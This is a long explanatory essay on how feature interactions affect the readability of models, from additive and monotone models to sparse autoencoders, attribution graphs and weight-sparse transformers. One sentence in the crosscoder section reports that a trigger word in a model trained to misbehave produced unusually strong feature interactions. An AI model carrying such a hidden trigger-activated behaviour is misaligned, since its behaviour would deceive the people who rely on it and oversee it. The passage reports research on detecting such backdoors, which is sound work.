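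The mildest restriction keeps all the features and interactions but requires effects to be monotone. An effect is monotone increasing if raising the feature never lowers the output, whatever the values of the other features. Schneider and colleagues note that lenders' models often have to meet this condition. The function f = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂ meets it, because raising x₁ adds either 4 or 10. The exactly-one rule does not, because raising x₁ can raise or lower the output. Monotone models can therefore contain interactions that change the size of an effect, but not ones that reverse it. A refused applicant may not know how much a higher income would help, but can be sure it would not hurt. The condition also helps with untested combinations, because if the model approves one applicant, it must also approve anyone with a higher income who is otherwise the same.

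### Additive models with selected pairs

A generalized additive model adds up one curve for each feature, with no interactions. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) describes a standard way to fit the curves. The algorithm starts with rough guesses, adjusts each curve in turn to account for whatever the others leave unexplained, and repeats until the curves stop changing. Because the model is additive, a reader can study each curve separately.

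A GA2M is a generalized additive model with some pairwise interactions added. An algorithm called FAST helps choose them. It starts from a model with only main effects and estimates, for each pair of features, how much adding their interaction would reduce the squared error.

Suppose the true process is f above, and the data also contain an irrelevant feature, x₃, with all three features independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. As the earlier decomposition showed, a model with only main effects predicts 1.5 too low when x₁ and x₂ agree and 1.5 too high when they differ. Adding an interaction between x₁ and x₂ would remove all this error. Adding one between x₁ and x₃ would remove none, because the errors average zero for each combination of x₁ and x₃ values. FAST therefore ranks the x₁–x₂ pair first. It would fail on the odd-number rule for three switches, because no pair reduces the error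 there.

The explainable boosting machine is a GA2M built from many small trees. Training adjusts each feature's curve slightly, one feature at a time, over many rounds. The analyst sets the number of pairs. With the bank's eight features and three pairs, the reader sees eight curves and three grids, and every prediction is the sum of 11 numbers and a constant. In Liu and Hiabu's model of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, so the reader sees one curve for working days and another for days off, when demand is concentrated around midday.

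The method has weaknesses even without high-order interactions. Schneider and colleagues complain that it uses every feature, trains slowly, and often produces curves that rise and fall many times. They also point out that it could not enforce monotone effects during training.

### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for readable models comes from hospital data. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below average. The pattern in the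 data was real, but sending these patients home because of it could have been fatal. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because they could not tell whether it had learned similar patterns.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data and trained a GA2M on it. The model again gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Because asthma had its own term, experts could see the problem and correct it by editing that term.

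An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because hospitals had treated the patients in the test data the same way as those in the training data. More rows would only have made the estimate of asthma's apparent benefit more precise. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could have made the error harder to find, because the new model might have learned the same pattern from related features, such as medication.

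This is strong evidence that being able to read a model matters, but weaker evidence that interactions are what make models unreadable. People first found the problem in a set of rules, and rules can combine several conditions. The additive form made the effect easy to isolate and edit, but people didn't need that form to see it.

### What simpler models cost in accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions …* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. She says that when the features are meaningful, many different models usually predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. A readable model also helps analysts find mistakes in the data, which can make the next version more accurate. Räz states her claim cautiously, saying that in many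 cases interpretable models will not reduce accuracy.

A 2026 benchmark by Liu and Hiabu had mixed results. They tested models on 27 regression tasks and singled out ten on which the results of their own method, Tensor Separation Learning, range from good to poor. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out data for the explainable boosting machine, with at most 20 pairwise interactions, and for the best of three ensembles with deeper trees.

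| Task | Explainable boosting machine | Best deeper ensemble | Extra error of the simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish toxicity | 0.947 | 0.980 | −3% |
| Abalone | 2.20 | 2.18 | 1% |
| Processor activity | 2.35 | 2.19 | 7% |
| California house prices | 48,866 | 44,971 | 9% |
| Red wine quality | 0.599 | 0.541 | 11% |
| Miami house prices | 91,777 | 82,325 | 11% |
| Social mobility | 20.21 | 17.65 | 15% |
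| Brazilian houses | 3,327 | 2,303 | 44% |
| Naval propulsion | 0.0015 | 0.0009 | about 67% |
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 369 | 371% |

Using the simpler model raises the error by a median of about 11%. For red wine, this means an error of 0.60 points instead of 0.54, which few people would notice. For the auctions, however, the simpler model's error is almost five times as large. On the superconductivity data described earlier, every additive model had at least twice the error of the random forest.

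Liu and Hiabu used only one random split of each dataset and reported no confidence intervals, so differences of a few per cent could easily reverse. Taking the best of three ensembles on the test data also slightly overstates the ensembles' performance.

A restricted model can do poorly for reasons other than its lack of high-order interactions. On the California data, XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, had an error of 55,235 when its trees were capped at depth two, which allows only pairwise interactions. This was 23% worse than with deeper trees. But the researchers also limited the capped version to fewer than 100 trees, while the deeper one could have up to almost 1,000. The explainable boosting machine, which also includes no interactions beyond pairs, closed most of the gap.

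Rudin's claim therefore seems about right for many tables of meaningful features, but not for all. An analyst can't know in advance whether it holds for the bank's task, so they have to look for a good simple model before concluding that none exists.

### Searching for the best compromises

Analysts can automate this search by generating several models at once, each with a different balance between accuracy and simplicity. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, note that it is often unclear how to weigh competing goals before seeing the alternatives. They recommend finding the Pareto-optimal models, those that can't improve on one goal without getting worse on another. Suppose one loan model is 90.0% accurate with 12 interacting pairs, another is 89.6% accurate with two, and a third is 89.5% accurate with three. The third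 is worse than the second on both counts, so the bank can discard it. The bank must then decide whether 0.4 percentage points of accuracy are worth ten extra pairs.

Schneider and colleagues built a search of this kind to maximise accuracy while minimising the share of features the model uses, the share of feature pairs that may interact, and the share of features whose effects are not guaranteed to be monotone. Each candidate specifies how to train boosted trees by listing the features to leave out, the groups of features that may interact, and the groups whose effects must be monotone.

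The search begins with 100 plans. It uses a filter to favour informative features and FAST to favour promising pairs. It then creates new plans by copying a group of features from one plan into another and by moving features between groups at random. After training each new model, it checks which features and interactions the trees used and updates the plan to match. Finally, it keeps the plans that offer the best and most varied compromises.

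Schneider and colleagues tested this on 20 yes-or-no classification tasks, with ten runs per task. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows how often the search found a model at least as good as a competitor on all four goals and better on at least one.

| Competitor | Search with no depth cap | Search with trees of depth two |
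|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 81% | 74% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 46% | 36% |
| XGBoost tuned for accuracy | 40% | 31% |
| Elastic net (a linear model that can drop features) | 30% | 28% |

In 40% of runs, the search found a model that was at least as accurate as tuned XGBoost on the test data and no more complex by any of the three measures. This supports Rudin's argument, since simple and accurate models existed but ordinary tuning had not found them. Capping interactions at two features made only a moderate difference.

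The comparison favours the search in some ways. Schneider and colleagues did not tune the random forest. They also counted every feature in the random forest, XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine as non-monotone, even if its effect rose steadily, because those models did not guarantee monotonicity. But each competitor had the same eight hours of computing time as the search, so together the competitors had more.

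A separate comparison suggests that the restrictions themselves were useful. The researchers ran a standard search for the same four goals over XGBoost's ordinary settings, without choosing features, groups or directions. The range of compromises it found was usually no better and often much worse. But they concede that a model can score well on all three simplicity measures and still be complex. The measures count interacting pairs but don't account for how complicated each interaction is.

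### High-order interactions that people can read

All these methods are designed to reduce interactions, but some high-order interactions are easy to read. Suppose a model values a house by starting at 200,000 and multiplying by 1.3 for its size, 1.5 for its location and 1.1 for its garden, which gives 429,000. The three features interact, but a reader can look up each factor separately, and the garden always adds 10%. A model like this with eight features has an interaction of order eight, but it can be shown with eight curves, one for each feature.

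Separable models generalise this idea by adding up several products, each made of one-feature functions. Tensor Separation Learning, the method that Liu and Hiabu propose, builds its model in stages, and each stage is the difference between two products:

f(x) = Σ [A · a₁(x₁) · a₂(x₂) · … · aₚ(xₚ) − B · b₁(x₁) · b₂(x₂) · … · bₚ(xₚ)]

The sum is over the stages, each with its own constants A and B and its own curves. To fit a stage, the algorithm starts with flat curves and repeatedly splits the range of one feature where this reduces the error most, changing the height of the curves on each side of the split. It combines many such fits, each made on a random sample of the rows, then fits the next stage to the remaining errors.

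All the curves are positive, which makes them easier to interpret. Liu and Hiabu illustrate the alternative with an earlier separable method that allows negative factors. The true function was x₁²x₂(1 + x₃), and the method recovered it almost perfectly as

(−11.84) × (−0.57x₁²) × (−0.45x₂) × (−0.33(1 + x₃))

The four minus signs cancel, so the predictions are right. But the curve for x₁ falls as x₁ moves away from zero in either direction, so a reader who looked only at that curve might wrongly conclude that extreme values of x₁ always lower the output. If all the curves are positive, raising one factor always raises the product it belongs to.

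This solution limits what a single stage can represent. When all the curves are positive, the sign of a stage depends on a sum with one contribution from each feature. A single stage therefore can't reproduce the earlier example, f = (x₁ − 0.5)(4x₂ − 1), whose output is positive for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and negative for the other two combinations. Reproducing it takes two stages and four products, even though the whole function fits in a table with four cells.

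Among the interpretable models in the benchmark, separable models did best overall, with the lowest error on 19 of the 27 tasks, compared with five for the explainable boosting machine. The earlier method won 13 of those 19 tasks, and versions of Tensor Separation Learning won the other six. However, five of the eight interpretable entries were separable models, so they had more chances to win.

They did especially well when effects multiply. On the social mobility data, the earlier method had an error of 7.73 and Tensor Separation Learning had 9.48, compared with 17.65 for the best deeper ensemble. But on the red wine and fish toxicity data, Tensor Separation Learning did worse than the explainable boosting machine, which Liu and Hiabu still recommend for largely additive problems.

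### What happens as products accumulate

A single product is easy to read, but accurate models often need several. Raising Tensor Separation Learning's limit from two stages to ten cut its error from 54,558 to 49,376 on the California data and from 1,136 to 624 on the auctions. With eight features, two stages have up to 32 curves and ten have up to 160.

The curves also become harder to use. Suppose a stage predicts 300 − 200 = 100, and a larger house multiplies the first product by 1.2 and the second by 1.4. The prediction becomes 360 − 280 = 80, so the extra size lowers it. If the second product had started at 100, the prediction would have risen from 200 to 220. To tell whether the same two factors raise or lower the prediction, the reader therefore needs to know the current size of each product, but not the individual features behind it. A reader can keep track of two products, but 20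 is far more than people can relate to one another at once.

The California model is a real example. House prices are high at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. A product of one curve for longitude and one for latitude is therefore also high where the longitude of Los Angeles crosses the latitude of the Bay Area, which is in the desert. For one desert location, the first stage of the ten-stage model contributes $298,745, the third subtracts $115,753, and the others bring the prediction to $149,491. This is close to the actual median value of $141,500, but anyone who read only the first stage would think houses there were expensive.

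A model can also predict well while showing a pattern less clearly. On the bicycle data, two stages of Tensor Separation Learning had almost the same error as the explainable boosting machine (55.19 against 55.36). But the Tensor Separation Learning curve for days off still had morning and late-afternoon peaks, which the explainable boosting machine's curve mostly lacked.

Different curves can also describe the same function. When Liu and Hiabu fitted one stage 389 times to random samples of the same data, they got two quite different sets of curves with similar predictions. The method averages only fits with similar curves, so the curves it shows the reader are stable but aren't the only correct ones.

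### Readability differs in kind

Räz gives a more general reason not to judge readability by the order of interactions. He argues that people understand different kinds of model in different ways. They understand a linear model through its formula. An extra thousand of income has the same effect for every applicant, so a reader only has to learn it once. People understand a decision tree through how it divides the cases. One branch gives no information about what happens on another, so the reader has to start with the whole tree and work down.

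MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) combines the two approaches. It builds a model from pieces that are zero up to some point and then follow a straight line, and it can multiply together pieces for different features. It sets the model's size by penalising both the number of terms and the number of points where the lines bend. Räz notes that no theory determines how to balance these two kinds of simplicity, so analysts choose a balance that works in practice.

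A generalized additive model allows much more complicated curves than MARS but no interactions, so neither is clearly more readable. Räz identifies four things that reduce interpretability: more input variables, a larger model, more complicated curves, and interactions of higher order and complexity. He doubts that a single score could rank all models, because improving one of these can make another worse. He doesn't think this makes interpretability ill-defined, since it is clear what a reader can learn from a linear model, a tree or a set of curves.

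His argument is conceptual, and he didn't test it on readers, but it fits the examples well. A tree of depth six can contain interactions of order six, yet it has at most 64 rules, and a loan officer needs only one to explain a decision. A sum of 500 trees of depth two has no interactions above order two, but each decision depends on all 500 trees. Reducing the order of interactions is therefore a reasonable way to simplify a given kind of model, though interaction order is a poor basis for choosing between kinds.

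Räz places deep neural networks at the unfavourable end of all four dimensions. They usually have many inputs and parameters, and they are highly nonlinear, with many high-order interactions. We therefore can't tell from their opacity alone how much of it comes from interactions.

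## Counting variables and interactions inside large neural networks

Analysts have to look inside large neural networks to find out how much interactions contribute to their opacity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that developers design the training process but almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. To count the interactions in such a mechanism, analysts must first decide what the variables are.

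### Tokens, neurons and internal features

The input variables of a language model are its tokens. Their meaning is clear, but their positions don't have fixed meanings like the columns of a table. The third column of the bank's data always contains debts, while the third token of a prompt may be "bank" one time and "not" the next. An analyst may therefore learn nothing about one prompt from an interaction between the third and ninth tokens of another.

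Neurons stay the same from prompt to prompt. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that neurons tend to be active in patterns that match no human concept.

One possible cause is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues explored with very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). An internal feature is a pattern a network represents in its activity, such as "this text is about debt". According to this hypothesis, a network represents more internal features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions.

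Suppose a network has to store three internal features, A, B and C, in two neurons whose activities can be negative. The network can give each feature its own direction on a plane whose axes are the two activities, 120 degrees from the others. To read a feature, a later layer measures how far the activity extends in that feature's direction and replaces negative values with zero.

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
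|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three internal features, so it has no single meaning. The storage works perfectly when only one feature is present, but when A and B occur together, each halves the reading of the other. This is an interaction by the usual definition, but it arises because the network is short of space, not because A and B are related.

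The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows very quickly with the number of neurons. A layer of several thousand neurons could therefore represent millions of features with little interference, as long as few of them are active at once.

### Extracting internal features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small separate network that rewrites the activity of one layer, a, as a much longer list of numbers, z, and then reconstructs the activity from that list:

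z = max(0, W₁a + b),  â = W₂z

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b to minimise

|a − â|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each position in z is a candidate internal feature, and researchers work out its meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly.

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it approximates a step of the computation. A crosscoder uses one list of internal features for several layers, so it can detect a pattern that persists across them.

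The best-known counts come from models that are now old. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million internal features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI researchers extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Anthropic later used 30 million features across all layers to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

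The analyst chooses the length of the list, so these numbers don't measure how many concepts a model has. About 65% of the 34 million positions for Claude 3 Sonnet were never active, leaving about 12 million. A longer list may also split one internal feature into several narrower ones. The number of variables therefore depends on the level of description, as Dubova and colleagues warned is true of components in general.

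Twelve million internal features form about 72 trillion pairs, each a possible interaction. Fewer than 300 features were active at a typical token, so fewer than 44,850 pairs could matter there, which is still far too many to read.

The lists are also incomplete. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When the OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

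### From a list to a graph

Even a complete list of internal features would not explain a prediction. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan, and the active features include "missed payments" and "seasonal work". The refusal may depend on missed payments alone, on either feature, or only on both together. To find out which, the analyst has to know how the features affect each other and the output.

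*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how variables inside a network interact on a single prompt. The method first replaces parts of the network with a transcoder, whose internal features can each contribute to several later layers. It then adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, so that the altered network gives exactly the same answer on this prompt. It also freezes the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others. After these changes, the input to each internal feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier internal features and errors, and the graph shows each contribution as an arrow.

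In one example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that "Dallas" activated internal features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence than the graph alone because it changed the supposed cause and produced the predicted effect.

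A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They could typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The error terms represent a separate loss, the computation that the transcoder failed to capture. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest transcoder without error terms predicted the same next token as the original model only about half of the time.

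In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues write that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Gao and colleagues caution that circuits found with such methods may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose.

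The arrows can also hide interactions. Suppose an internal feature becomes active only when its total input exceeds 1, and two earlier features contribute 0.7 each. Together they activate it at a strength of 0.4, but neither could activate it alone. The graph shows two equal arrows, which looks like a simple sum, and the reader has to know the threshold to see that both are necessary. Freezing attention hides another kind of interaction, because the graph does not show why the model attended to "Dallas".

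### Measuring interactions between internal features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a measure of the interactions that a list of internal features leaves out. It assumes that someone who understands a model should be able to write a short proof of how well it performs. Running the model on every example also proves this, but that proof is as long as the computation and requires no understanding. A proof that handled internal features one at a time would be much shorter, but interactions between the features would make it inaccurate.

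Internal features interact at the neurons. Suppose a neuron replaces negative totals with zero, and two features contribute 3 and −2. Separately they would produce outputs of 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but together they produce 1. The measure takes the largest contribution to each neuron at each token and counts every other contribution as interacting with it. The strength of each interaction is the size of the smaller contribution times the size of the neuron's outgoing weights, up to a normalising constant. The computation grows in proportion to the number of internal features, whereas for exact Shapley interaction indices it grows exponentially.

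The measure can overstate interactions. If the contributions are 3 and 2, the neuron outputs 5, the sum of the separate outputs. The contributions don't interact in the ordinary sense, but the measure still counts the 2. It is better understood as a cautious estimate of how wrong an account could be if it treated contributions one at a time. The researchers checked the measure by removing different contributions from the network, and the results were broadly similar when they used Shapley–Taylor indices instead.

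The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 internal features. On average, the largest contribution to a neuron made up only 30% of the total size of all contributions to it. The researchers then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the smaller contributions. This raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with about 20% more error.

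They also tested the effect of giving each neuron only its largest contribution. In the layer they examined most closely, an ordinary crosscoder then kept 10% of its full reconstruction's performance, while one with a moderate penalty kept 63%. A stronger penalty halved the performance of the full reconstruction. The internal features remained about as easy to describe in words as before, according to tests in which GPT-4o judged whether descriptions matched the texts.

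The penalty changed the crosscoder but not the story model, so the amount of interaction between internal features depends partly on how we describe the model. In the earlier price example, taking logarithms similarly turned a product into a sum. An analyst who finds many interactions inside a network can't be sure the computation requires them, because another set of features might describe it with fewer interactions.

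Some interactions were informative. The researchers grouped the 1,536 internal features into 73 clusters by how strongly they interacted. They then gave GPT-4o descriptions of features from one cluster and asked which of five other descriptions belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a version of the model trained to misbehave after a trigger word, the trigger produced unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger.

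The trade-off between the penalty and reconstruction error looked similar in models whose sizes differed about a thousandfold. But the measure covers only one type of layer and leaves out attention. The proofs also remain hypothetical, because the errors are still too large for the method to guarantee anything useful about a whole model.

### The claim that few interactions matter

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University is more optimistic. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) report that a language model typically uses only 50 to 150 interactions between the words of a given prompt. These counts exclude interactions between internal features.

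The method masks words by replacing them with a neutral value, runs the model on every combination of masked and unmasked words, and records its score for a particular next word. The interaction of a set of words S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, and v(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible. For two words, the sum is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. Treating f = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂ as a two-word model gives 22 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 6, the coefficient of x₁x₂.

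These are called AND interactions because they contribute only when every word in the set is visible. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of "green hand", which means a beginner, though neither word has that meaning alone.

An OR interaction contributes when at least one of its words is visible, which makes it useful for describing redundant evidence. Suppose an image classifier recognises the sky if any of ten patches is blue. One OR interaction describes this rule, but it would take 1,023 AND interactions, one for every non-empty set of patches. The method therefore splits the model's score into an AND part and an OR part, and searches for the split that leaves the fewest strong interactions.

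The full set of interactions reproduces the model's score for every combination of masked words. This follows from the algebra and would hold for any function, so it is not strong evidence that the interactions describe how the model works. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the interactions might be only a mathematical transformation. The claim that a short list of interactions is enough to reproduce the scores does need evidence.

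Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that AND interactions are few under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than a certain number of words.
- On average, the model becomes more confident as more words become visible.
- Its confidence doesn't fall too steeply when words are masked.

In tests of three language models on 1,000 sentences, the second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The models averaged 29 to 51 interactions per sentence out of a possible 1,024, well below the theoretical limits of 184 to 293. Sentences that failed the condition averaged 43 to 80 interactions, still far fewer than the maximum.

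The sparsity proof covers AND interactions. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that nobody has proved sparsity for explanations that use AND and OR interactions together. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) argues that the result should extend to OR interactions, because an OR interaction is an AND interaction with masked and unmasked words swapped. That argument is reasonable for each type separately, but the figure of 50 to 150 interactions for the combined method still has only experimental support.

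### What "few" means

In their experiments, Lou and colleagues treated only ten words from each prompt as variables, chosen at random from the meaningful words, because the number of runs doubles with each additional word. In a 1,000-word prompt, ten words form 45 of the 499,500 pairs, or about 0.009%. Researchers can therefore infer little about the number of interactions in a long prompt from a count among ten words, and they need approximate methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX for long prompts.

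A list of 50 to 150 interactions is a long explanation for an input of only ten words. An additive model would need only ten numbers, and a model that also included every pair would need 55. The list is short only compared with the more than a thousand possible interactions of each type.

The count also depends on the threshold below which interactions are ignored. Ren and colleagues, for example, set it at 5% of the strongest interaction's strength for their language models. A hundred ignored interactions at 4% could together have a considerable effect, though the researchers' graphs suggest that most ignored interactions are much closer to zero.

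The number of interactions in a function can also depend on the kind of interaction used to describe it. SPEX describes the odd-number rule for ten switches with a single odd–even interaction. Describing the same function with AND interactions takes all 1,023 non-empty sets of switches, 386 of which pass the 5% threshold. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their result fails for rules of this kind, which violate the condition that confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible. They consider such tasks not typical of classification.

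### From one input to the whole model

A model can use few interactions on each input and still contain a vast number. For example, a model might store a separate response to each of ten million phrases. A typical sentence might contain twenty of them, so each explanation would be short. But an auditor who read a thousand explanations would have seen at most 20,000 phrases, or 0.2% of those the model stores.

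The auditor can use explanations of single inputs to understand the whole model only if the same interactions recur across inputs. Li and Zhang tested this on small networks that classified tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. For inputs of the same category, a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong interactions in each input. When an interaction recurred, it usually pushed the output in the same direction.

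This is good evidence that the interactions are more than a product of the algebra, but the test conditions were favourable. In one test, every shape was a motorbike divided into the same eight to ten parts, such as the seat and the front wheel. In a game of noughts and crosses, the researchers considered only positions with one particular winning line. Language has no fixed list of parts, so it is harder even to tell when two prompts contain the same interaction.

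Lou and colleagues compared pairs of language models on the same prompt. Depending on the pair, 2 to 22 interactions were common to both models, while 58 to 78 were not. The shared interactions were stronger and usually involved fewer words. By the researchers' measure, they accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction among the more advanced models tested.

That measure lets opposing effects cancel before it compares them. If the shared interactions add 3 to a score, and the others add 5 and subtract 4, the measure compares 3 with 1 and attributes 75% of the prediction to the shared interactions, although the sizes of the others total 9. Lou and colleagues regard the cancelling interactions as noise. But if a user deletes a word that belongs to only one of them, the other is no longer cancelled and the output can change sharply. Someone who has to judge one model can't ignore such interactions,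 just as a bank can't ignore spurious interactions in its loan model.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to be simpler inside, rather than searching for structure in finished ones. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron could combine only a few inputs. This limits how much an analyst has to consider at each step. It doesn't strictly limit how many variables can interact across the whole network, because if every neuron combines two inputs, five layers can still combine 32.

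The models learned from Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, and counted the connections that remained. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense network with the same overall prediction error.

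The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. The two signals interact, because the type of mark matters only where there is a mark, but the interaction is easy to follow. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything outside the circuit, but it failed when they removed only the circuit.

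Another circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Two brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over forty. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting an unexpected failure is a good test of understanding, and average accuracy alone would not have revealed the cause.

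These results support part of the thesis, since restricting how variables combine made the networks easier to follow without reducing the training data. But they show that interactions between inputs don't fully explain why a network is opaque. On the quotation task, the dense and sparse networks both output the closing mark that matches the opening one. An analyst who compared only inputs and outputs would find much the same interaction in both, even though the dense network uses many more connections to produce it.

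For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. The researchers also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, but describe the results as preliminary.

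### Explaining individual weights

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the weight may have a different role in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a short description could specify when a weight matters across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for identifying such tokens.

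The researchers tested each rule by removing the weight and then restoring it only where the rule applied. Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover very little. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and work reliably on new text.

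| Model | Zero weights | Sampled non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | about 99% | 15% |
| Sparse story model | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | none required | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | none required | 0.4% |

The two story models best show that the number of connections makes a large difference to how many weights go unexplained, because they have the same architecture and learned from the same collection of stories. If these rates held for a layer with a million weights, the sparse version would have about 20,000 non-zero weights, of which about 18,000 would lack a reliable rule. The dense version would have about 985,000 weights without a reliable rule.

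However, most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule, and a rule identifies when a weight matters but not what it does. The test may also be unfair to dense networks. If dense networks store internal features in overlapping directions, we shouldn't expect any single weight to have a simple role, and a better choice of variables might make these networks more readable.

### Whether more data makes networks easier to read

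An early experiment suggests that more data can help. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress and reconstruct artificial examples. Each example contained only a few of 10,000 possible features, and in the main experiments the network had to pass them through a layer of two neurons.

With only a few training examples, the network represented each example as its own direction in that layer. Its feature directions looked disorderly, and it reconstructed new examples badly. With many examples, it could not store them all and instead used directions to represent a few general features, which also worked for new examples. With an intermediate number, it did neither well, and its error on new examples peaked.

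The size of the dataset therefore changed what the network's variables were. A network trained on little data would have looked disordered to an analyst searching for general features, even though it stored its training examples in a neat pattern. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more rows simply made a network more opaque. But these networks were far simpler than any language model, and their features were independent of each other, so the experiment can't show what happens when larger datasets contain interactions for a network to learn.

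*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image models that differed in size, architecture and training data, which ranged from about a million images to hundreds of millions. Participants saw images that activated one unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then said which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 120,000 answers.

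Neither larger models nor larger datasets made the units easier to understand, and no model did better than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. This is evidence against the idea that scale alone makes networks easier to understand, but there was also no sign that more images made the units harder to understand. The models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of data. The test also considered units one at a time, so it did not directly measure interactions, and superposition would make single units unreliable evidence of what a network represents.

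The next year, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with an automatic score in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), which let them examine more than 800 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. Accuracy can come from more data, a larger network or a better design, and we can't tell from this correlation which of these is responsible.

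Data quality matters as well as quantity. When Li and Zhang gave some training examples random labels, without changing the number of examples, the network's interactions became less likely to recur from one input to another. They attribute this to memorisation, since a wrong label gives the network no general pattern to learn.

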